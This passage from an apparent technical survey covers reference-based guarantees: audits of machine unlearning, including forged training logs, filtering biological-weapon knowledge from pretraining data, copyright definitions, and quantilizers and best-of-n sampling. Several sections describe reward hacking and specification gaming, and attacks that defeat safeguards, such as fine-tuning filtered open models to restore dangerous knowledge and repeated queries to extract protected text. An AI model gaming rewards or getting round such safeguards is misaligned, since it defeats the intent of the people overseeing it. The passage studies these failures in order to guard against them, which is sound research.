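Researchers often support claims of approximate unlearning by showing that the adjusted parameters are close to those of a retrained model. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that this does not prove the data was unlearned, because different datasets can produce the same parameters. They compare a model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants hers back, the builder can give her a spare lent by the other without changing the castle.

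Real records are seldom identical, but each training step moves the parameters by the average of the changes computed from the examples in a batch. Averages over large batches tend to be close together, so a batch without Ann's record can produce almost the same step as one that includes it. Without changing the model at all, a company could look for such batches, substitute them in its training log and present a log in which Ann's record never appears. An inspector who recomputed each step would get the next recorded set of parameters, within the error that different hardware causes anyway.

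Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that, for data drawn from a common source, the probability that suitable substitutes exist approaches one as the batches grow. They tested forging on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular image, they drew random batches without it and kept the one that led closest to the original parameters. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance from the original parameters was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. They tested only a sample of individual steps in this one network, and they accept that a stricter inspection might catch their version of the attack.

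They conclude that an audit can only establish which procedure a company used. The definition of exact unlearning still holds if it describes a procedure run many times, but a single finished model or training log cannot prove deletion. They suggest cryptographic methods that prove which data a computation used. These would not be enough alone, because a company could use Ann's record to find substitute batches by forging and then compute honestly on them. An auditor would also need to know how the company selected the data.

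Xu and Strohmer (2025) argue in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* that defining unlearning by comparison with a clean retrained model presupposes that model and only shifts the problem to verifying that it is clean. If the company supplies the retrained model and nothing ties the company to its original training procedure and random choices, it can pass the comparison without deleting anything.

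Xu and Strohmer propose a test that needs no second model. An auditor feeds the released model inputs drawn either from the remaining data alone or from a mixture that includes the deleted data, and tries to tell from the outputs which source was used. The model passes if, starting from even odds, no output shifts the odds by more than a factor of e^ε. The test's advantage is that an auditor with the original data can run it. But a model that never saw the deleted records could still fail. If the deleted records were all the pictures of the digit 7, a model retrained without them would label 7s as other digits, and the mixture would produce those labels more often. The proof that passing the test implies closeness to the retrained model assumes that both models perform well on the remaining data and that the retrained model's outputs are similar for the two sources, so the guarantee still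 depends on how the retrained model behaves.

### An audit of deletion procedures

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audit the procedure, as Thudi and colleagues recommend. Their auditor can run the training and deletion algorithms as often as needed, and knows the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data. The auditor does not see any other random choices, such as the noise that some methods add. The test works as follows:

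1. Set aside a pool of records that might be deleted and divide it into batches.
2. Choose half of the batches at random, train on them together with the rest of the data, then delete them. The other half never enters the training.
3. Using only the resulting model, guess which batches it was trained on. The auditor may skip doubtful ones.
4. Repeat this and count the correct guesses.

The auditor guesses by comparing the model's confidence on each record with its confidence in earlier practice runs. If deletion is perfect, about half the guesses will be right. A certified procedure with a δ of zero keeps every resulting model within ε of the same reference, so any two of them are within 2ε of each other, which limits how often the auditor can be right. A score above that limit shows, with 95% confidence, that the true ε is larger than claimed.

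They applied the test to small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, and to a model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The table gives the lower bounds on ε for three methods that lack a valid proof. In the random split, the deleted pictures were a random sample, while in the split by category, they came mostly from different categories than the remaining pictures.

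| Method | CIFAR-100, random split | CIFAR-100, split by category | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the remaining data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent on the deleted data | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

An ε of 81.5 permits a probability ratio of more than 10^35, so these methods clearly had not produced anything like a retrained model. But this ε covers about 2,250 deleted pictures together. It could be that high even if each picture contributed only 0.04, so the audit doesn't show that any one person was badly exposed.

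The Hessian-based update uses the curvature of the training objective to estimate how the parameters would have moved without the deleted data. It has a proof of certified unlearning, but the proof assumes that the objective is convex (roughly, that it has a single valley), and neural networks violate this assumption. The method had the highest bound in the table, so a certificate is not reliable when its assumptions fail. Gradient ascent was almost undetectable on Shakespeare but obvious on pictures, so passing an audit on one dataset is little evidence that a method would pass on another.

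The methods whose proofs did apply passed. For one of them, model clipping, the lower bound was about zero at every setting, even with a claimed ε as high as 100,000. A claim that weak rules out almost nothing, so the result may reflect a weak test as much as good deletion. On simple convex problems, the lower bounds were closer to the claimed values. With a claimed ε of 5, one version of the test gave lower bounds of 0.29 and 1.45 for two methods.

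This audit, like audits of differential privacy, needs too many training runs to be practical for a large language model. It also shows how well an unlearning procedure works, but not whether the company used it when Ann made her request.

### Influence and ability

Whether the retrained model is itself safe depends on why someone wanted the data deleted. If Ann objects that a company used her records without consent, retraining without them resolves her objection. Companies and governments also hope to use unlearning to remove dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Retraining may achieve very little for this purpose, because it removes only the influence of the deleted documents, and the model may still have the ability if it can learn the same thing from other data.

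In a privacy example from Bogen and colleagues, a company retrains its model without one person's data but keeps the data of many similar people. A user then enters the person's address and demographic details, and the model correctly infers a health condition. The deletion was perfect, but the harm is already present in the reference, as with the smoker's insurance premium.

Dangerous knowledge is even harder to separate from harmless knowledge, because much of it follows from harmless material. Bogen and colleagues observe that one can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high school chemistry curriculum. Deleting a few papers on toxic molecules leaves that curriculum in place, but deleting the curriculum too would ruin the model for legitimate chemistry. Someone has to decide which data to delete, and each choice defines a different retrained model. Researchers often call retraining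 the "gold standard" of unlearning, but how good a standard it is depends on that choice.

A user can also restore deleted information, for example by pasting a removed paper into a prompt. The model can then reason about the paper as though it had been in the training data, because retraining changes what the model has stored but leaves its general skill at reading and reasoning, which the company usually wants to keep.

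Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing data from suppressing outputs, which can be done by further training or by a filter that blocks certain answers. Most methods that researchers call unlearning for language models suppress outputs. Suppression addresses dangerous outputs directly, but it may leave the knowledge in the parameters. After some of these treatments, further training on unrelated, harmless text has brought the dangerous ability back.

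### Building the reference by filtering

Nobody knows how a retrained model would behave until someone trains it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons, training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text, as the comparison, and the others on text from which they had removed documents on the dangerous topics.

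The team used another language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. The stronger of their two filters removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, the weaker filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones, so it removed only 5%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

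The filtered models did much worse on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological weapons, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Because the parameters were public, it mattered more whether an attacker could train the knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. This is good evidence that leaving material out of the training data gives more durable protection than suppressing it later.

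O'Brien and colleagues removed a whole topic, including many harmless documents, which is very different from deleting particular files that someone has complained about. Their models were also weak, because the team trained them only until they could score 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%. A more capable model might work out more of the missing material from ordinary biology, but an experiment at this scale can't show how much.

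The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who trained the model further and then supplied the missing documents. The safety of a filtered model with public parameters therefore also depends on how hard those documents are to find.

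## Copyright protection: the model trained without the protected work

Exact unlearning requires a company to produce a model trained without the deleted file. Near access-freeness, the copyright definition of Vyas and colleagues, is less strict. It allows a company to train on a protected novel as long as its model's outputs stay close to those of a model trained without the novel.

The definition is modelled on American copyright law. To prove infringement, the owner of a work must show that the defendant had access to it and produced something substantially similar to its original expression. Anyone may use a work's facts and ideas, and the law permits independent creation. In an example the Supreme Court gave in 1991, two poets who know nothing of each other write identical poems, and both poems qualify for copyright. The amount of similarity allowed depends on the work. Haviv, Elkin-Koren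 and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, explain that a mostly factual news article has "thin" protection, which covers only near-verbatim copying. A novel has "thick" protection, so even a reworded version can infringe if it keeps the characters and story structure. They add that no court had yet ruled decisively on whether a model's outputs infringe, largely because plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence.

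### The definition

Let safe_C be the "safe" model chosen as the reference for a protected work C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every protected work C and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x)

This is a ratio bound, applied separately to each prompt, so it also limits the probability of producing anything substantially similar to C.

Differential privacy restricts the trained model itself, while near access-freeness restricts only its outputs. A model could store its whole training set in its parameters and still satisfy near access-freeness, provided it never reproduced the protected works. The budget can also be much larger than in differential privacy, because a protected passage contains many more bits than the few needed to disclose a medical diagnosis.

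In one experiment, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to a set of small training images, and the resulting model reproduced both. They then discarded any output that was more than 2^500 times as likely under this model as under a model trained without one of the pictures. This removed 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 new samples copied either picture. Even a factor as large as 2^500 leaves the probability of an exact copy negligible, because by their estimate a model trained without a given image would generate it exactly with a probability of around 2^−7680. This estimate covers only exact copies, but an inexact copy can also infringe.

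### Combining two models

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data into two shards, as SISA does for unlearning, and train one model on each. If every work appears only once, at least one of the two models has never seen it and can serve as its reference. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, divided by a constant Z that makes the total equal one:

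p(y | x) = min{ q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x) } / Z

Suppose poem A is in the first shard and poem B is in the second, and each model outputs the poem it memorized half the time.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 50% | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 2.5 in a billion |
| Poem B | 1 in a billion | 50% | 1 in a billion | 2.5 in a billion |
| A new sonnet | 30% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
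| A new limerick | 20% | 30% | 20% | 50% |

The smaller values add up to 40%, so Z is 0.4 and the combined model is at most 2.5 times as likely as either original model to produce any given output. The budget k is the base-2 logarithm of 2.5, or about 1.3 bits. Each original model had memorized a different poem, but the combined model almost never recites either one.

Z equals one minus the total variation distance between the two models, so k grows as the models overlap less. It is about 0.014 bits at a distance of 0.01 and 6.6 bits at 0.99. If the models have no output in common, they can't be combined. If poem A were in both shards, both models would reproduce it, and so would the combination. A work that appears in m places can require m + 1 shards.

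*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) avoids splitting the data by using an existing model as the reference. It pairs Llama 3.1 70B, which may have learned from protected books, with a much smaller reference model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method mixes the two models' probabilities, staying as close to Llama's as the remaining budget allows. On excerpts from 16 novels under copyright, it closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between Llama and the small model. With the same level of protection, web searches supported 53% of the factual claims in the biographies it wrote, compared with 9% for the small model alone.

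The measured results are more reassuring than the formal guarantee, because the main version limits KL divergence. The smallest budget tested was 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens, or 20 nats in total. Suppose the small model would produce a passage with probability e^−300, roughly what one might expect for a hundred tokens. The two-bin calculation for KL divergence shows that this budget still allows the mixture to reproduce the passage about 7% of the time.

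### Copying within the definition

The computer scientist Aloni Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that models can satisfy near access-freeness and still reproduce training works word for word. One of the proofs needs only a single prompt. It imagines a training method that builds an ordinary model and also files every training work under a description of its ideas. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the work filed there. A request for rhyming advice on getting through life, for instance, could return the whole of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

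If the two-shard construction is applied to this method with the book in the first shard, the first model returns the book with certainty when given that prompt. The second has no matching entry and answers as an ordinary model, giving the book a probability of, say, 2^−1000. The smaller of the two probabilities is zero for every output except the book, so dividing by Z raises the book's probability to one. The construction still satisfies its theorem, because k may differ from prompt to prompt, and for this prompt it is 1,000 bits. The prompt contained only ideas, which anyone may use, but they were enough to identify the book.

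Fixing k in advance for all prompts blocks this trick, but Cohen shows that a user can still get around the limit by asking many questions. Suppose the reference model only flips fair coins, so it has clearly copied nothing. The model under test also answers with heads or tails, but prompt number j tilts the coin slightly towards the jth bit of the training data. With k at 0.1, the favoured side may come up 53.6% of the time instead of 50%. Repeating a prompt about 2,700 times and taking the majority answer recovers its bit with 99.99% reliability. A text of 1,000 characters has about 8,000 bits, so a user could recover nearly all of it from about 22 million answers, each within the limit.

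Both constructions are contrived, and Cohen grants that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. The paper also reviews an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that gives some evidence of the weakness in practice. They queried a protected image model repeatedly and kept the output most like a chosen picture. With the picture's original caption as the prompt, this raised the rate of infringing results from 0.4% to 13.6%. With prompts optimized for the attack, the rate rose from 8.5% to 77.4%. Their version of the protection kept a fixed share of outputs instead of applying a fixed threshold, so the original guarantee doesn't strictly cover it.

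The definition sets its reference separately for each prompt, but people read an answer, refine their request and edit the result. A limit on each answer therefore doesn't limit what they end up with.

Cohen calls a training method tainted if one fixed procedure can use the resulting model to copy a work from any training set, given only the work's ideas. The procedure can't contain the text of every possible work, so the copied expression must come from the model. Near access-freeness permits tainted methods, and Cohen argues that no meaningful definition of copyright protection should permit them.

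### The clean room

Companies that reverse-engineer a competitor's product sometimes use a "clean room", where a team receives a description of what the product does but never sees the product itself. Any resemblance in what the team builds is then independent creation. Cohen bases a new reference on this practice. The reference is a whole interaction between a user and a model, in which the user may send any number of prompts, may already know protected works, and finally produces a work of their own. In the clean room for a protected work c, the same user with the same knowledge interacts with a model trained without c or anything that stems from it, such as copies, parodies and adaptations.

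Two probabilities define the guarantee:

- A user is *β-blameless* if, in the clean room for any protected work c, they have at most probability β of producing something substantially similar to c, or to any other protected work from which nothing in the training data stems. This must hold whatever else the user knows.
- A training method is *(κ, β)-clean* if every β-blameless user has at most probability κ of copying any protected work when using the real model.

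Someone who pastes a poem into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it would also copy the poem in the clean room, so they aren't blameless and the definition's guarantee doesn't cover them.

Differential privacy can provide this guarantee if the dataset is *golden*, meaning that at most one item in it stems from any given protected work. A golden dataset could include the *Abbey Road* album cover or one parody of it, but not both. It could include any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright. Cohen proves that training with (ε, δ)-differential privacy on a golden dataset is (κ, β)-clean whenever

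κ ≥ (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

where N is the number of protected works from which something in the dataset stems. Because the dataset is golden, moving to the clean room for one work removes at most one item. Differential privacy then limits how much that removal can change the probability of anything the user does with the model, over any number of prompts. Adding up the risk for all N works gives the formula.

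The factor N makes the result weak for large datasets. With an ε of 5, 200,000 protected works and a negligible δ, the bound is about 3% for a user whose β is one in a billion. That might satisfy someone writing a wedding toast, but a novelist who wants a risk of one in a billion would need a β of about 3 in 10^17. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. Cohen suggests that one in a million would be enough for the toast, but the bound is then above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The bound is probably pessimistic because it counts every protected work, even though a realistic picture of a bird, for example, carries no risk of resembling the Cat in the Hat.

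Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and one large enough to pretrain a language model is hopeless. This leaves fine-tuning, which has the same gap as it had for privacy. If the pretrained model has memorized a novel that is absent from the fine-tuning data, a careful user might accidentally reproduce the novel even in the clean room. That user would no longer count as blameless and would lose the protection.

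Both definitions assume that copying is rare under the reference. In the original definition this is an assumption about a model, but in the clean-room definition it is mostly an assumption about the user, and nobody can check it, not even the user. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can avoid copying works they know, except that they seem to manage it every day. Cohen therefore suggests a rule for damages that doesn't require judging the user. The company pays if the copied work appeared too often in its training data, which experts can establish by examining the data.

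### Whether the law makes this comparison

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, object that near access-freeness compares the model with the wrong thing. Infringement depends on whether the defendant copied the plaintiff's work, and it is no defence that the defendant would otherwise have copied the same thing from somewhere else. They adapt an example from the judge Learned Hand, in which someone who has never read Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" independently composes the same poem. The new author would hold a copyright in the new poem, and anyone who copied it would infringe, even though copying Keats's would be lawful.

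The real model did train on the work, so the owner can still show access, and a good counterfactual can't excuse an output that is similar. Cohen accepts this and concludes that access is a red herring. Any protection comes from making similar outputs unlikely, and *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (2024) likewise rests the case for the definition on substantial similarity. The reference model must therefore rarely produce similar outputs, and a model trained on other copies of the same work may not meet this condition. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann consider removing all duplicates and similar works a substantial practical obstacle.

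*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that limiting a work's influence is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because the law allows and often encourages authors to draw on earlier works. The rap group 2 Live Crew took much of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody, and the Supreme Court did not hold them liable. A model trained without the song would be very unlikely to write that parody, so a model required to behave similarly would also be unlikely to write it.

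Even a reference model that was trained on the song and uses it only in lawful ways might not allow the parody, because a near access-free model must stay close to the safe models for all protected works at once. If the safe model for some unrelated novel was trained without the song, the parody would be improbable under that model, so the near access-free model would also have to make it improbable.

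The approach is too lenient when protected expression reaches the model through another work. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could infringe Goldsmith's copyright without access to the photograph. Open licences don't remove this risk. Cohen points out that even a licensed derivative can lead a model to copy the original unlawfully. The small reference model used by He and colleagues could have this problem too.

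Cohen agrees with these criticisms but calls the idea of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man. He wants a condition sufficient to prevent copying, so one that is too strict can be improved, but one that is too lenient fails. This is why the clean room removes derivatives along with the original. The reply is logically sound, but someone must still work out which items derive from which works, and a mistake can leave protected expression in the reference.

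Haviv and colleagues, including all four people who wrote the earlier critique, would judge outputs directly. They would ask, among other things, whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity persists across varied prompts, and whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original. The comparison with a model trained without the work then becomes one piece of evidence among several. It may be hard to carry out for a famous character. Image models can draw a recognizable Super Mario from prompts that don't name him, and removing any one picture of him from the training data would leave all the others.

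## Quantilizers: the actions a trusted source might take

The references for privacy, unlearning and copyright all lack some piece of data. A quantilizer's reference is instead a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a competent person, would take each possible action. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015 as an alternative to agents that maximize an estimate of utility. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of a maximizer that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the better-scoring actions that the trusted source might take.

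### The bound and its proof

Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, U(a) its estimated utility, and q a number between 0 and 1. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by U and takes actions from the top of the ranking until their total base probability is q. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. When q is 0.1, it draws from the best-scoring tenth of what the source would do. When q is 1, it imitates the source, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that considers only actions the source might take.

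Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. For every action wholly inside the top fraction, Q(a) equals γ(a)/q. The action at the cutoff may get less, and everything below it gets zero. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

which is a ratio bound of 1/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a)

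The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that from the trusted source, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. These bounds hold for any harm that the designers forgot to include in U.

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected U among all strategies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the source's for every non-negative cost function. If a strategy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the source does, it exceeds this limit under a cost function that is positive for that action and zero for all others. Every permitted strategy must therefore take each action at most 1/q times as often as the source does. Expected U is highest under that bound when the highest-scoring actions get as much probability as it allows.

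The theorem assumes that the designers know the base distribution and know nothing about the cost except that it is never negative. Designers who know more about the cost may be able to do better. For example, if they know that only financial transactions can cause serious harm, they can imitate the source on transactions and optimize freely elsewhere.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to shorten its waiting list and scores each plan by how many names it would remove. The base distribution covers the plans experienced hospital managers would choose, and one manager in 100,000 would delete the list.

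| Plan | Names removed | q = 1 (base) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the list | 5,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Reschedule all operating theatres | 900 | 0.399% | 3.99% | 39.9% |
| Share patients with nearby hospitals | 800 | 0.6% | 6% | 60% |
| Operate at weekends | 600 | 3% | 30% | 0 |
| Hire temporary surgeons | 500 | 6% | 60% | 0 |
| Move minor operations to clinics | 400 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
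| Send appointment reminders | 300 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Remove duplicate entries | 200 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Extend the working day | 150 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Order a review | 50 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Ask staff for ideas | 20 | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 3% | 0 | 0 |

A maximizer would delete the list every time. The quantilizer deletes it once in 10,000 times at a q of 0.1 and once in 1,000 times at a q of 0.01. The expected number of names removed rises from 228 for the managers to 564 for the quantilizer at a q of 0.1 and 844 at a q of 0.01.

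The smaller q is worth using only if deletion isn't too harmful. If the harm is equivalent to a million names, the expected harm is 10 under the base distribution, 100 at a q of 0.1 and 1,000 at a q of 0.01. Subtracting this from the expected benefit leaves 218, 464 and −156. A q of 0.01 is then worse than imitating the managers, although deletion is still rare. The designers therefore need at least a rough estimate of the expected harm under the base distribution to choose q, although the proof doesn't require one.

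### What has to be true of the base distribution

The guarantee is useful only if disasters are much rarer than q under the base distribution and the expected harm under that distribution is still tolerable when multiplied by 1/q. The construction ensures neither condition. With q set to 1 in 100,000, the hospital's quantilizer would always delete the list.

Disasters can be rare overall but common among the best-scoring actions. Suppose 0.9% of managers would shorten the list by reclassifying sick patients as not ready for surgery, and this scores higher than any honest plan. Managers as a group then look trustworthy, but a 0.01-quantilizer reclassifies patients about 90% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) finds a similar condition for an agent in an environment where some states are corrupt, meaning they display a false reward. The agent visits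 every state and then settles in one chosen at random from those with a high observed reward. Its average loss is close to zero when corrupt states are a small fraction of the total.

MIRI mentions two other weaknesses. One arises when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A central banker's routine decisions, for instance, might do great harm or great good, and the two might cancel out on average. A quantilizer can multiply the harm by up to 1/q without multiplying the good, because benefits that U leaves out don't affect which actions the quantilizer selects.

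The other weakness is that the ratios for single steps multiply over repeated decisions. For example, a trading system might decide every minute whether to buy or sell one share, with a coin flip as the base distribution. Another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. No decision is more than twice as likely as under the coin flip, yet the sequence could encode any program, including a destructive one. If each decision caused its own separate harm, the total expected harm would be at most twice that of the coin flips, but here all the harm comes from the combination of decisions.

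Quantilizing over whole plans restores the bound, because the ratio applies to the entire sequence of actions. But the agent can then improve very little on the source. A ratio of 100 spread evenly over 1,000 decisions lets each choice become only about 0.5% more likely than it is under the source.

### Carey's analysis and experiments

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared quantilizers with pure optimization and pure imitation. The analysis splits the true value of an action into an explicit reward U, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which they left out. It assumes that the average implicit reward under the demonstrations is at least −k. If I is never positive, so that U can only overstate an action's value, the true performance of a q-quantilizer is at least

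E_Q[U] − k/q

With the right q, no other strategy has a better guarantee. In the hospital example k is 10, which gives the figure of 464 for a q of 0.1. Some methods that mix optimization with imitation have no guarantee. For example, an agent that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of the two can put all its probability on an action the source almost never takes.

The conclusion changes if U can also understate an action's value. When hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, no quantilizer in between has a better guarantee than both pure optimization and pure imitation. When neither losses nor gains are limited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

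In the hospital example, suppose asking staff for ideas has a hidden benefit worth 10,000 names, and hiring temporary surgeons has a hidden harm of the same size. Managers ask staff 7% of the time and hire surgeons 6% of the time, so their hidden effects average +100 and their record looks good. A 0.1-quantilizer never asks staff and hires surgeons 60% of the time, for an average hidden effect of −6,000. This is still within the bound on expected harm, which is ten times the managers' average hidden harm of 600. But anyone judging the managers by their overall results would have missed that harm, because the hidden benefit of asking staff outweighed it.

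Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments whose stated reward differed from the real goal.

| Environment | Demonstrations | Stated reward | Real goal | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
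| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

The quantilizers learned by imitating the demonstrations that scored best on the stated reward. They did better on the real goal than the optimizer in all three environments, but they did worse against plain imitation than the theory might suggest. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, with a q of 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments, including Video Pinball, the only one of the three where the theory gave a guarantee.

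One possible reason is that there were too few examples. The best 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, compared with 38 attempts in Hopper. Carey also notes that a network trained on samples only approximates the quantilizer's distribution, so its performance can fall below the guarantee. The experiments used small networks, and are better evidence about the danger of optimizing a bad reward than about how a quantilizer built from a modern model would perform.

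### Where the base distribution comes from

A uniform distribution over everything a machine can do is easy to specify but almost useless, because nearly every random sequence of motor commands would make a household robot twitch on the floor. For the robot to make coffee, q would have to be so small that the bound of 1/q would be too large to be useful. If the distribution instead comes from people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a q of 0.25 is enough to outperform them.

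Demonstrations like these cover only tasks that people have already done many times. For new tasks, designers would need a model that predicts what a person would do, and both good and bad predictors cause problems. If a very good predictor gives 99.9% probability to one action, a 0.01-quantilizer takes that action at least 90% of the time, so it hardly improves on the person. The rest of its choices come from the remaining 0.1%, which may reflect the predictor's mistakes more than anything the person would consider doing. A worse predictor gives the quantilizer more actions to choose from, but more of them are errors, and the quantilizer favours the errors that score well.

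One proposed remedy is to ask what the person would do in slightly different circumstances, for example with the options in another order or after thinking of a random word. People often miss a good plan simply because it didn't occur to them, and a small change might bring it to mind. But the changes can also make the predictions worse. For example, knowing whether the person would wear a coat in a warmer room doesn't help predict whether they would wear one in the actual room.

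People disagree about how hard it is to build a quantilizer today. A contributor to the newsletter of the research organization Forethought considers how to train one an open problem. Commenters on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* think it is fairly easy with a language model. One could sample many answers from a model believed to be safe, score them with a second model, and keep sampling until an answer scores above the chosen percentile. This solves the sampling problem, but someone still has to show that the first model is safe.

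In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey observes that a model of human text acts like a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a person would write the prompt. If that probability is one in a billion, continuing the prompt can make a text up to a billion times more likely than it is in human writing as a whole. Dangerous text that is rare in human writing can therefore still be common in the model's answers. Designers can instead use the prompted model as the base distribution, but then they need evidence about how it behaves with that prompt.

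### The bits-of-choice objection

The pseudonymous writer itaibn0 argued in 2021, in a post listed in GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer with a very short output. Choosing one of 2^n options takes n bits, so a q-quantilizer would match an optimizer that can output about log₂(1/q) bits. For a q of 0.01, that is 6.6 bits. The argument has two halves:

1. *The optimizer can do as well as the quantilizer.* Fix a public list of random samples from the base distribution. On average, one sample in every 1/q falls in the top fraction q. The optimizer can find one near the start of the list, and giving its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits.
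2. *The quantilizer can do as well as the optimizer.* If the base distribution consists of random programs, any strategy that takes n bits to write down has a probability of at least 2^−(n+c), for some constant c. A quantilizer with a q that small scores at least as well as the strategy.

MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were generally dissatisfied with the idea, so itaibn0 concluded that quantilizers were a failure too.

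The second half doesn't apply to the base distributions that Taylor had in mind. Hospital managers don't choose plans by running random programs, so a destructive plan that takes few bits to write down can still be extremely unlikely to come from a manager. The first half is correct, but the optimizer's few bits only select among things a manager might have done. Choosing one of 100 managers' plans takes about 6.6 bits, and is much less dangerous than sending 6.6 bits to a missile launcher.

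The objection does show that a quantilizer's safety comes from the base distribution, and that limiting optimization only preserves some of it. Counting bits also makes the problem with repeated decisions clear, because a thousand decisions at a q of 0.01 amount to about 6,600 bits of choice, enough to write a short program.

### The best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling is a widely used method closely related to quantilization. A language model generates n answers to a prompt, a reward model (a model trained to predict answer quality) scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. This method obeys a ratio bound of n because the chosen answer can be harmful only if at least one of the n samples is harmful, and the probability of that is at most n times the probability for a single sample.

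Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that a random sample scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, the probability of choosing y is

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

They also showed that the KL divergence from the original model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier researchers had taken to be the exact value. For example, if a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar upper bounds for Rényi divergences. As the order of the divergence increases, these bounds approach ln n, which corresponds to the ratio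 bound of n.

For the best of 100 samples, the KL limit is 3.6 nats, which on its own would allow a one-in-a-million disaster to happen about 31% of the time. The ratio bound lowers that to 0.01%.

A 0.01-quantilizer has the same ratio bound of 100, but it always picks from the top 1% of answers, while the best of 100 samples falls in the top 1% only 63% of the time. Drawing 1,000 samples and returning one of the top ten at random comes closer to a quantilizer. Each drawn sample has at most a one in ten chance of being returned, so the ratio bound is 1,000 divided by 10, which is again 100.

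These bounds protect against rare disasters, but they don't prevent *reward hacking*, where answers get higher scores while their real quality falls. Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly 50% of the time, gives an ordinary wrong answer 48% of the time, and gives a wrong answer that the reward model overrates 2% of the time. If the overrated answers score highest and the correct ones come next, the highest-scoring of n samples is correct with probability 0.98^n − 0.48^n. This probability rises from 50% for one sample to 88% for five, then falls to 13% for a hundred. The ratio bound still holds for a hundred samples, but it is useless there because it limits the probability of an overrated answer only to 100 times 2%, which is more than one.

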